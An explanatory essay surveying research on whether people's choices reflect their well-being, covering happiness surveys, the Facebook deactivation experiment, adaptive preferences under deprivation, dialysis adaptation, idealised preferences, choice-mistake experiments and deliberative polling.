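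Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Asking both questions together probably exaggerated the gap. When separate groups answered them, the average difference fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. On the other hand, a single scenario can miss people who would give up happiness if the terms were different. When Benjamin and colleagues varied the salary in one scenario, 22% of people with otherwise consistent answers gave mismatched ones at one or more of the salaries, compared with an average of 12% at each salary.

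In a small additional test, students compared a world with the political and economic freedoms women have gained in recent decades to a world without them. Among students who chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, more chose the world with the freedoms than the one without. These students may have been wrong about which world would make them happier, but their choice did not depend on that prediction.

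### A decision that mattered

All these choices were hypothetical, but the same four economists studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a computer matches them using a method that gives them almost no reason to misreport their preferences. They usually think about the ranking for months. Shortly after the deadline for submitting rankings, 561 students rated their top four programmes on nine features and predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each.

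The economists then estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' rankings, and how much it would have had if they had ranked programmes by expected well-being:

| Feature | Actual ranking | Expected happiness | Expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Future career | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Suits a partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
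| Life seems worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

As in the wetland example, dividing one weight by another gives a trade-off. In the students' actual rankings, one extra point of prestige made up for losing about 1.6 points of social life (2.5/1.6). It made up for only about 0.26 points when judged by expected life satisfaction (0.7/2.7), and for none when judged by expected happiness.

Students' willingness to accept a few hard years in order to be happier later does not fully explain the gap. The economists also asked students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years after training, the rest of their career and retirement. Even when these predictions were combined with those for training, in whatever proportions best fitted the rankings, prestige had a weight of only 0.3. Wrong forecasts cannot explain the gap either, since both columns are based on what the students expected at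 the time. The students seem to have wanted prestige partly for its own sake, or for reasons that questions about happiness do not capture.

The two kinds of evidence still often agreed on which of two programmes was better. If one programme is better in most respects, it will rank first under almost any set of weights. A government could therefore use well-being surveys with some confidence to choose between two clearly different policies, but it would be riskier to use them to calculate how much money would compensate people for aircraft noise. Only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, so the exact weights may not hold for medical students in general.

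### A month without Facebook

The medical students' choices conflicted with their own predictions, while Facebook users' choices conflicted with how they felt afterwards. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to leave the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. Of the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to leave and kept the rest as a control group.

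People who left Facebook for a month reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed, with an overall improvement of about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who left would report higher well-being than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 52.5% of the time. This effect is small, though Sunstein notes that it is 25–40% of the usual benefit of therapy. Brief text-message surveys during the month showed no significant improvement in how people felt at the time. Yet Sunstein reports that when the month ended, those who had left still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off Facebook for another month.

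People may have overvalued Facebook out of habit or because they could not imagine life without it. They used it less after the experiment, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual economic measures may overstate its value to users. However, if a month without Facebook had fully corrected the mistake, the price people asked to give it up should have fallen much further. Sunstein suggests that people may have started from their earlier figure and adjusted it too little, or may not have noticed that they felt better, which is quite believable given how small the improvement was.

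Alternatively, people may have wanted things from Facebook that the well-being questions did not measure. Those who left knew less about the news, and some people would accept a little more anxiety to stay informed. Sunstein also mentions contact with friends and family, but people who left spent more time with them in person, so this explanation is weaker.

A third possibility is the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described, in which people use a product only because everyone else does. Sunstein reports that students in that study wanted $59 on average to stop using TikTok for a month, but would pay $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to stop together. This cannot be the whole explanation for Facebook. The people who left did so while most of their friends stayed, which should have made them feel worse if they were in a trap, but they reported feeling better. Either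 they lost something other than well-being by missing out, or they feared a loss that didn't happen.

The prices may also make the conflict look larger than it is. People who left gained about an hour a day, so $100 comes to less than $4 an hour. In a national survey, Sunstein found that Facebook users would pay a median of $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 to give it up. If the lower figure is right, the conflict is small. He doubts both numbers, because people may resent paying for something that has always been free, and may not think about what else they could do with $99.

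The drop in later use is the best evidence that some people had been making a mistake, because they had tried both ways of living and then chose more in line with how they said they felt. But the month away may also have broken a habit. Asking people beforehand how they expected to feel would help to tell these explanations apart, as it would for the man choosing between two jobs.

The experiment has other limits. It did not test people who wanted more than $102 to leave Facebook, and they may have benefited from it most. It took place in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, when political posts may have been unusually upsetting. The participants also knew they had left Facebook, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

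### Can we rank average happiness?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raised a more basic objection, which applies whenever researchers compare the average happiness of two groups. Suppose people in two towns answer a question with three possible answers:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| South | 30% | 40% | 30% |

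If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If "very happy" scores 5 instead, South leads 2.6 to 2.4. If "not too happy" scores −1 and the others keep their original scores, North leads 1.6 to 1.4. The answers show only an order, so we cannot tell from them which scores are right. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, as Bond told Purdue University (2019).

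Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose that on this assumption North has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while South has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. North then seems happier. But if h measures happiness in a way that fits everyone's answers, so does eʰ, because it keeps everyone in the same order. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

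average of eʰ = e^(μ + σ²/2)

This is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 for North and e^1.52 ≈ 4.57 for South, so South is now happier. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, we can reverse the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. The ranking is safe from such reversals only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine prominent topics in happiness research, including the effects of age, marriage and disability. None of the standard findings followed from the survey answers without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look instead at indicators such as suicide, illness and length of life. These are easier to count, but they measure little of most people's daily lives, and somebody still has to decide how much each one matters.

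Other economists accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, so that one step near the top means far more than one step near the bottom. The available evidence suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed comparing medians, since stretching the scale does not change which person is in the middle. In the example, North has the higher median whether we use h or eʰ. But a median can miss a large benefit to a minority, as it did in the Exxon Valdez survey.

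Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer looked for extra information in how quickly people answer. Someone far above the boundary between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should choose "very happy" faster than someone just above it. In their 2023 study, response times contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from those assumptions. Together, the replies make a good case for trusting large, consistent differences between groups, and for trusting small differences that depend on the scoring much less.

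Satisfied preferences are also hard to compare between people. Choices alone could not show whether a man or his sister cared more about coffee, and adding up what people would pay assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Both kinds of evidence are more reliable when one person compares two options, as in the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether different people mean the same thing by "very happy".

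### When a seven is not a seven

Two people with equally good lives may rate them differently because one avoids the ends of the scale or has a stricter idea of a good life. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and two co-authors tried to measure these habits with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 people online, they found large differences in scale use that were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard comparisons but not others.

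Random assignment should make strict and generous raters equally common in both groups of the Facebook experiment, but it would not help if leaving Facebook changed how people rate their lives. A woman who no longer sees her friends' holiday photographs might call the same life an eight instead of a seven. On the life-satisfaction view she is better off, but a hedonist would want to know whether her days had become any more pleasant.

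## What do preferences formed under deprivation show?

When someone accepts bad conditions that she cannot change, her acceptance is weak evidence that the conditions suit her. She may have given up hope, or made the best bargain available to her. But her life may also be better than it looks from outside, and studies of illness suggest that outsiders often miss this. Philosophers discuss such cases as adaptive preferences, meaning preferences shaped by the lack of better options.

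### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise the idea that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes is no loss to him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping him away.

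The standard also gives no guidance if people adapt completely. Suppose villagers would come to want a school if the government built one, and to want none if it didn't. They would get what they want either way, so the government couldn't use their wants to decide whether to build it.

A fox with an adaptive preference, as Elster defined it, has stopped wanting sweet grapes. It is not mistaken about anything, unlike a fox that wrongly believes the grapes are sour and could find out by tasting one.

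Elster objected only to some ways of adjusting desires to circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want less, which Elster called character planning. The fox's wants change because a psychological drive works "behind his back". Elster thought that character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they have, while people like the fox lower their opinion of what they lack. A man who becomes a nurse after failing to get into medical school resembles the fox if he tells everyone that doctors are frauds, but not if he comes to love nursing.

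### Contentment in hard conditions

Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty in *The Standard of Living* (1985). He imagined a man who is poor, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen thought it absurd to say that such a man was doing well.

He also distinguished desiring something from valuing it. People without hope may stop desiring a thing to spare themselves disappointment, yet still think it worth having. The fox, by contrast, no longer sees anything good in the grapes. An interviewer who asked a destitute labourer only what he wanted would miss this difference. She might find it by asking what he would want if he thought he could get it.

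Sen's best-known example comes from Lal and Seal's (1949) *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, which covered an area near Calcutta in the year after the Bengal famine. By Sen's account, nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with two or three percent of the widows. He took this as a sign that widows had learned to expect very little.

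Those percentages alone don't show whether a widow felt well or felt ill and thought she had no right to complain. The widowers may also have been older or sicker. But other evidence supports Sen's reading. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) gives about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. In later surveys, people in the Indian state of Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar but reported more illness. Kerala's better schools and clinics probably teach people to notice illness and expect treatment.

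The philosopher Martha Nussbaum built on Sen's argument in *Women and Human Development*. She met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content. They demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they washed more often and kept flies off their food. They were pleased with these changes and did not want to go back, but a government that judged the programme only by whether complaints fell would have called it a failure.

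### The case for discounting adapted preferences

We can set out the argument that people draw from such cases in three steps:

1. A lack of options shapes people's preferences.
2. Preferences shaped in this way are poor evidence of what is good for the person.
3. Other people may therefore discount them.

The first step is often true. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and surgeons can reverse some colostomies but not others. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients of both kinds for six months, starting a week after the operation. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those with reversible ones did not. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers had predicted the result. The prospect of a better option seems to make it harder to be content.

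However, people can accept a bad arrangement without changing their preferences. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She never protested, because she knew nothing would change, but she may have wanted equal pay all along.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues that many supposedly adaptive preferences are sensible bargains of this kind. A simple bargaining model, which Sen used as a starting point for thinking about families, shows how they can arise. In John Nash's version, two people agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Suppose a couple have 10 units of income to share, and if they separated he would have 4 and she would have nothing. The largest product is (7 − 4) × (3 − 0) = 9, so he gets 7 and she gets 3. If she had the same preferences but could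 earn 2 on her own, the largest product would be (6 − 4) × (4 − 2) = 4, so he would get 6 and she would get 4.

Sen adds that a woman will get less if she gives little weight to her own well-being, which he thinks is common in traditional families. Her small share therefore does not show whether she wants too little or has too few alternatives. A job may be enough to help a woman with no alternatives, but a woman who puts everyone else first may hand over her wages. Khader advises finding out what a woman gets from a bargain before trying to end it, since she could otherwise lose her protection or income and gain nothing.

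The second step judges a preference by its origin, but by that standard we would have to distrust nearly all preferences. Most people marry one of the small number of people they happen to meet, and like the food they grew up with. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that an adapted preference can still give a person a good reason to act, as long as she would endorse it on reflection. The man who came to love nursing has a good reason to remain a nurse, even though he would never have tried it if a medical school had accepted him.

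Bruckner's reply is convincing about what people should do with the options they have, but it does not show that those options were fair. If the medical school rejected the man because of his race, his happiness as a nurse doesn't excuse the rejection.

Critics of adaptive preferences therefore need a way to decide which ones to distrust. Nussbaum relies on a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from assault. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, calls this approach perfectionist, meaning it depends on a particular view of what makes a life good. If so, whether Nussbaum distrusts a preference depends mostly on the list. She would distrust Jayamma's acceptance of low pay because low pay is bad for Jayamma, however the acceptance arose.

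Dismissing a preference as an adaptation to deprivation is hard to justify when people disagree about what is bad for someone. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and do not want a cure. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing this as adaptation, because the critic has to assume that disability is bad for them, which they deny. She points out that sexism makes many women's lives harder, yet people don't conclude that a woman who is glad to be a woman has an adaptive preference. Barnes's argument shows that critics need evidence of harm that is independent of their own dislike of the condition, though it does not prove that every contented disabled person is right.

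### When outsiders are mistaken

Researchers have collected such evidence for some illnesses. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

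| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The difference in reported mood was small enough to be due to chance, though the study could have missed a modest real difference. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point, making it unpleasant on average, while the patients' average mood was clearly pleasant. Treatment took only about nine hours a week, and people who imagine being on dialysis probably think too much about those hours.

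The patients also didn't realize how little kidney failure affected their mood, even though they lived with it. They thought they would have been much happier if their kidneys had never failed, and the mood they estimated was well above what healthy people reported.

Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the participants might have been unusually cheerful. However, patients who declined to take part but filled in a short questionnaire rated their typical mood at 0.74, almost the same as the participants did.

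Patients might also say they are more satisfied than they are. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test of this, in which researchers phoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The researchers told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and told the rest only that it came from a university. The two groups reported the same satisfaction.

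Another possibility is that illness changes what people mean by a number on a scale. In a second test, healthy people and people with diabetes or emphysema rated life with one of these illnesses, along with 26 other circumstances such as dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss. The patients rated their own illness less harshly than healthy people did but did not rate the other circumstances differently. A general shift in how they used the scale would have raised those ratings too.

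Unlike the fox, the patients still wanted what they could not have, even though their moods had adapted. Asked to imagine that they had ten years to live, people with colostomies said they would give up a median of 18 months to spend the rest without one. In an earlier study, many dialysis patients would have given up over half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

Loewenstein and Ubel think that people want health partly for what it allows them to do, which a measure of mood doesn't capture. The patients may also have been willing to give up so much time because they overestimated how much happier they would be, but one experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. People who were asked to think about how their feelings had faded after good and bad events in their own lives gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the exercise did not significantly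 change how many years of life they would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

These results undermine the third step of the argument. A person's own view may be poor evidence and still be better than an outsider's guess. If a doctor finds that a widow is anaemic, that is a reason to doubt her statement that she is healthy, but kidney failure is no reason to doubt a patient who says that she is in a good mood. The results do not show that contentment in poverty is reliable, because the dialysis patients had an average of 14 years of education and had known life without dialysis, whereas the women in Andhra Pradesh had never known anything but hunger and dirty water.

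Doubting a preference is also different from overruling it. Nussbaum wants governments to ensure that people can be well nourished but leave them free to fast. Governments can offer clean water or equal pay without first proving that people were wrong to live without them.

### Evidence that would help

The most useful evidence is what people choose once they have better options. Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum describes, spent years in an abusive marriage and seems to have regarded abuse as part of a woman's lot. After she left, she helped other battered women report their husbands to the police. Her later view deserves more weight because she had lived both in the marriage and outside it.

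New preferences can also be adaptations to new circumstances. Elster suggested that learning is harder to reverse than adaptation. If the women in Andhra Pradesh lost their clean water, they had probably learned something if they went on demanding it, and had probably only adapted to having it if they soon stopped caring. Researchers shouldn't take the water away to test this, but they can study what happens when droughts or budget cuts sometimes do. People may also praise a programme to please its staff, so researchers should return after the staff have left and see which new habits people have kept at their own expense.

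Comparing people who live in similar conditions but have different options can help identify bargains. Sen noted that in India the survival gap between the sexes was smaller in regions where women did more paid work outside the home. If women with their own income refuse an arrangement that their poorer neighbours accept, the neighbours probably accept it only because they lack better options. If both groups accept it equally often, the comparison is less informative, because they may all like it or may all have grown up believing that they should.

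Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse the way their preferences arose. The fox's preference depends on his not noticing what caused it, so explaining the cause should weaken a preference like his. If Jayamma heard that she had probably accepted low pay because protest seemed hopeless, she might well decide that she wanted more. But if someone suggested to a deaf woman that she prefers deafness only because she has never known anything else, and she considered this seriously and still did not want to hear, her preference would be harder to dismiss.

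Deprivation can also produce endorsement, as when a woman whose parents raised her to obey approves of her upbringing. Her approval counts for more if she has seen other ways of living and could safely choose one. Bruckner accepts that not just any reflection is enough, since people can endorse preferences that contradict each other. He also thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

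## Do information and reflection improve preferences?

Information and reflection help people correct some choices they come to see as mistakes. But reflection can also lead people to choose things they like less, and their conclusions can depend on who they talk to and how a researcher asks the question. Philosophers often define reflective preferences by conditions that nobody can fully meet, so experiments can test only whether moving closer to those conditions helps.

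### Four versions of the ideal

Suppose a woman who is afraid of flying plans to spend two days on trains to reach her sister's wedding. The economist John Harsanyi, much like Arneson, considered what a person would choose if she were fully informed, clear-headed and careful in her reasoning. In 1977 he called this her "true" preference. By this definition, the woman truly prefers the plane if she would take it once she was calm and knew the accident rates. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice when he added up people's preferences to judge a policy.

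The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without anyone telling them what to value. If a woman who takes the train because she dreads flying went over the accident rates before every trip and was still afraid, her preference for the train would pass Brandt's test. But vivid repetition can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who pictured the details of digestion before every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends, without discovering anything wrong with it.

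Peter Railton's 1986 account holds that what is good for the woman is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. This imaginary adviser isn't afraid of planes but knows that the woman is, and might recommend the train to spare her hours of terror. The adviser would also tell her to buy a guidebook, even though a fully informed person has no use for one, so the account avoids the odd result that a guidebook would do her no good.

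In John Rawls's (1971) method of reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever she trusts less until they fit. The method does not require full information. Rawls developed it for judgments about justice, but we can also apply it to the woman's choice between the train and a flight. She may believe that tiny risks shouldn't decide her plans, notice that she ignores larger risks whenever she drives, and book a flight. Or she may keep the train ticket and decide that the principle has exceptions.

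Harsanyi idealises the person choosing, Brandt idealises her exposure to facts, Railton idealises her adviser, and Rawls idealises the fit between her judgments and her principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) extends such ideas to everyone. In his proposal, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single person could acquire all the relevant knowledge, because some of it comes only from living in a certain way. Part of the experience of growing up Amish is not knowing the alternatives well, so someone who has already tried several other lives cannot have it.

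In practice, researchers can give people only somewhat more information and more time to think. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) assume that preferences formed closer to ideal conditions deserve more weight, but acknowledge that this may not always hold. For example, a patient who learns the risks of an operation, but not the risks of going without it, may make a worse choice than one who knows neither.

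### Letting people correct their own choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules, and then watched them break the rules. One rule was that an extra option you don't pick should not change your choice. Consider three bets:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
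- White: a 20% chance of $7

Someone who picks black when all three are available, but grey when white is removed, has broken the rule. White is plainly worse than black, so its only effect may have been to make black look good.

Before seeing any bets, participants decided whether a computer should apply each rule for them or leave them to choose. About 85% wanted the six standard rules and only about 10% wanted the opposite rules, so they were not just agreeing with everything. They then made 33 choices that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. People who had wanted a rule broke it at least as often as those who had not (30% versus 24% of the time).

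Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they wanted and the bets they chose. Participants could change the bets, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. This is what they did in 468 conflicts:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed bets to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore an extra option you don't pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
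| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the size of a prize that both bets share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both bets are mixed with the same third bet | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a bet with worse odds of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

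When people resolved a conflict, they usually changed their bets to fit the rule, which suggests that many of their original choices were mistakes by their own standards. But they also changed their bets to fit the opposite rules in 20% of conflicts, so some revisions probably came from a wish to follow whatever rule was shown.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that people revised reliably more for a standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases, the extra option and the chain of three choices. There was too little data to test some other rules fairly. For instance, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of making the same choice each time.

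They also tested the rule about extra options on 451 people online. On average, people who had broken the rule changed 21% of the conflicting choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real but much smaller than in the laboratory. Strangely, 51% of the online participants had wanted the opposite rule, so it is unclear how many understood the question.

Benjamin and his co-authors asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, and described the same investment in different ways. One version might show a gamble in two stages, and another the overall odds. When a student's choices were inconsistent, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The 237 students who returned for a second session revised 46% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of their consistent ones.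 By the end, they showed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%.

When the students reconsidered their choices, the random variation in those choices fell by an estimated 70%, but average risk aversion did not clearly change. If that holds generally, an economist who needs only the average attitude to risk can use people's first choices, while an adviser to one person would learn more from that person's revised choices. The estimates of risk aversion were noisy, though, and the students had no real money at stake.

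Other researchers have found that people break such rules on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used bets that gave people a reason to do so. In one, a computer drew a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Bet B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both bets give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A has better odds. But anyone who takes A and sees the number 90 will know that B would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might sensibly take B.

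Herweg and colleagues let people revise all their choices, not just the conflicting ones. They also left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard rules look better by comparison. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed her bets and ended up wanting the rule, and as intentional if she kept her bets and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations that fell clearly into one group were intentional, but for the better-odds rule, intentional violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes.

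The experiments seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled. Seeing both choices together removes the distraction of an irrelevant option, but it may only confirm the choice of someone who cares about something the rule ignores, such as regret. Researchers should therefore show people the best reason for breaking a rule as well as the rule itself, or they may mistake a preference for an error.

### A weekend of discussion

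James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. He ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Researchers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together for a weekend. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, after advisers with different views have checked the arguments for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end they repeat the survey in private, without having voted or tried to reach agreement. A control group answers the same questions without attending.

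The discussion seems to matter. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that when earlier polls separated the discussion from the reading, people who only received information changed their views little or not at all.

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for America in One Room to discuss 47 proposals. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of these at the start, and the parties' average views moved closer together on 20 of the 26. The views of 844 others, who formed the control group, hardly changed. Among Republican participants, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting immigrants who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Colorado Politics reports that support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell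 from 62% to 21%.

On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, rather than simply moving to the middle. Democrats' opposition to cutting refugee numbers rose from 58% to 75%, but the gap between the parties narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

Most of this did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed both groups again ten months after the event and found that participants' views had moved much of the way back. The remaining change disappeared in comparison with the control group. Fishkin and his colleagues reply that the purpose was to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice on a decision it is about to make, but less reassuring if we want to know what a person values, because we can't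 tell whether she forgot good reasons or merely escaped the influence of an unusual weekend.

A year later, the participants' voting intentions still favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and so they followed the campaign more closely. Part of the gap may also reflect differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend in Dallas and people who will only answer a survey.

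At a similar event in Philadelphia in June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters again changed their minds substantially, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025):

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 35% | 69% |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
| Protect areas zoned for single-family homes | 46% | 61% |
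| Make public universities free | 60% | 46% |
| Fund community land trusts for housing | 66% | 44% |

These figures cover only the participants and don't subtract any change among the 502 people in the control group. The Pennsylvania voters also considered a bond for every newborn. Support among Democrats fell only from 57% to 50%, whereas it had collapsed in Dallas. The proposals and samples were different, so this doesn't show that the method is unreliable, but it would be risky to treat either result as the settled view of informed Democrats.

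Discussion can also widen disagreement between groups. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, gathered 63 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other. Social pressure during the meeting does not fully explain the change, because people's anonymous opinions shifted too (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*).

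*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes a general tendency that this example fits, in which groups move further in the direction they already lean. This happens partly because members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for their own side, and partly because they adjust their views to match the people around them. Fishkin's mixed groups, balanced briefings and private questionnaires should weaken both effects. If so, the Dallas and Colorado results are consistent with each other, and they show that who people talk with and which arguments they hear can determine which way their views move.

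A Deliberative Poll's organisers choose what goes in the briefing, and even a careful choice involves judgment. A briefing with one argument for and one against may make a weak case seem as good as a strong one, even though it looks balanced.

### Thinking too much about reasons

People can also go wrong when they reflect alone. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11).

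A later experiment by Wilson and his colleagues is better evidence than the jam study, because disagreeing with an expert about jam is not necessarily a mistake. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with it than students who had chosen without doing so.

Wilson's explanation is that people concentrate on reasons they can easily put into words. It is easier to say that a poster is funny than to say why a painting is beautiful, so a student who has to give reasons may talk herself into choosing the funny poster. Her original taste returns after a few weeks, and she is left with a poster she no longer prefers. This explanation fits the earlier finding that people struggled to write useful instructions for an AI agent.

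Both experiments were small and were run before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, so the exact figures may be unreliable. A study using a different task gives the findings some support. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted the results of real games less accurately if they first analysed their reasons. A game has a right answer, so this study avoids the problem with the jam. Wilson also found that people who knew a subject well were less likely to change their attitudes when they explained them. Analysing reasons is therefore probably most harmful when someone has a clear feeling about an unfamiliar thing and few words for it, and less harmful when someone writes a list to compare pension plans.

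The reasons people give may also have little to do with their choices. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. Even on a generous count, people noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

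The effect also occurs with more serious questions. In 2012 the same team reversed people's written answers to questions about moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said. In another experiment with faces, people who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

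A person's fluent defence of a preference is poor evidence that she held it beforehand, and defending it can help to create it. The experiments suggest that an interviewer who summarises someone's views should check that the summary is right before asking her to elaborate. Participants did notice many of the swaps, so the experiments do not show that people have no firm values.

### Was there a preference to find?

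A deeper objection is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare pairs of bets, of roughly this kind:

- Safe bet: a 90% chance of $10
- Long shot: a 25% chance of $40

Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they chose the safe bet. The psychologists later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

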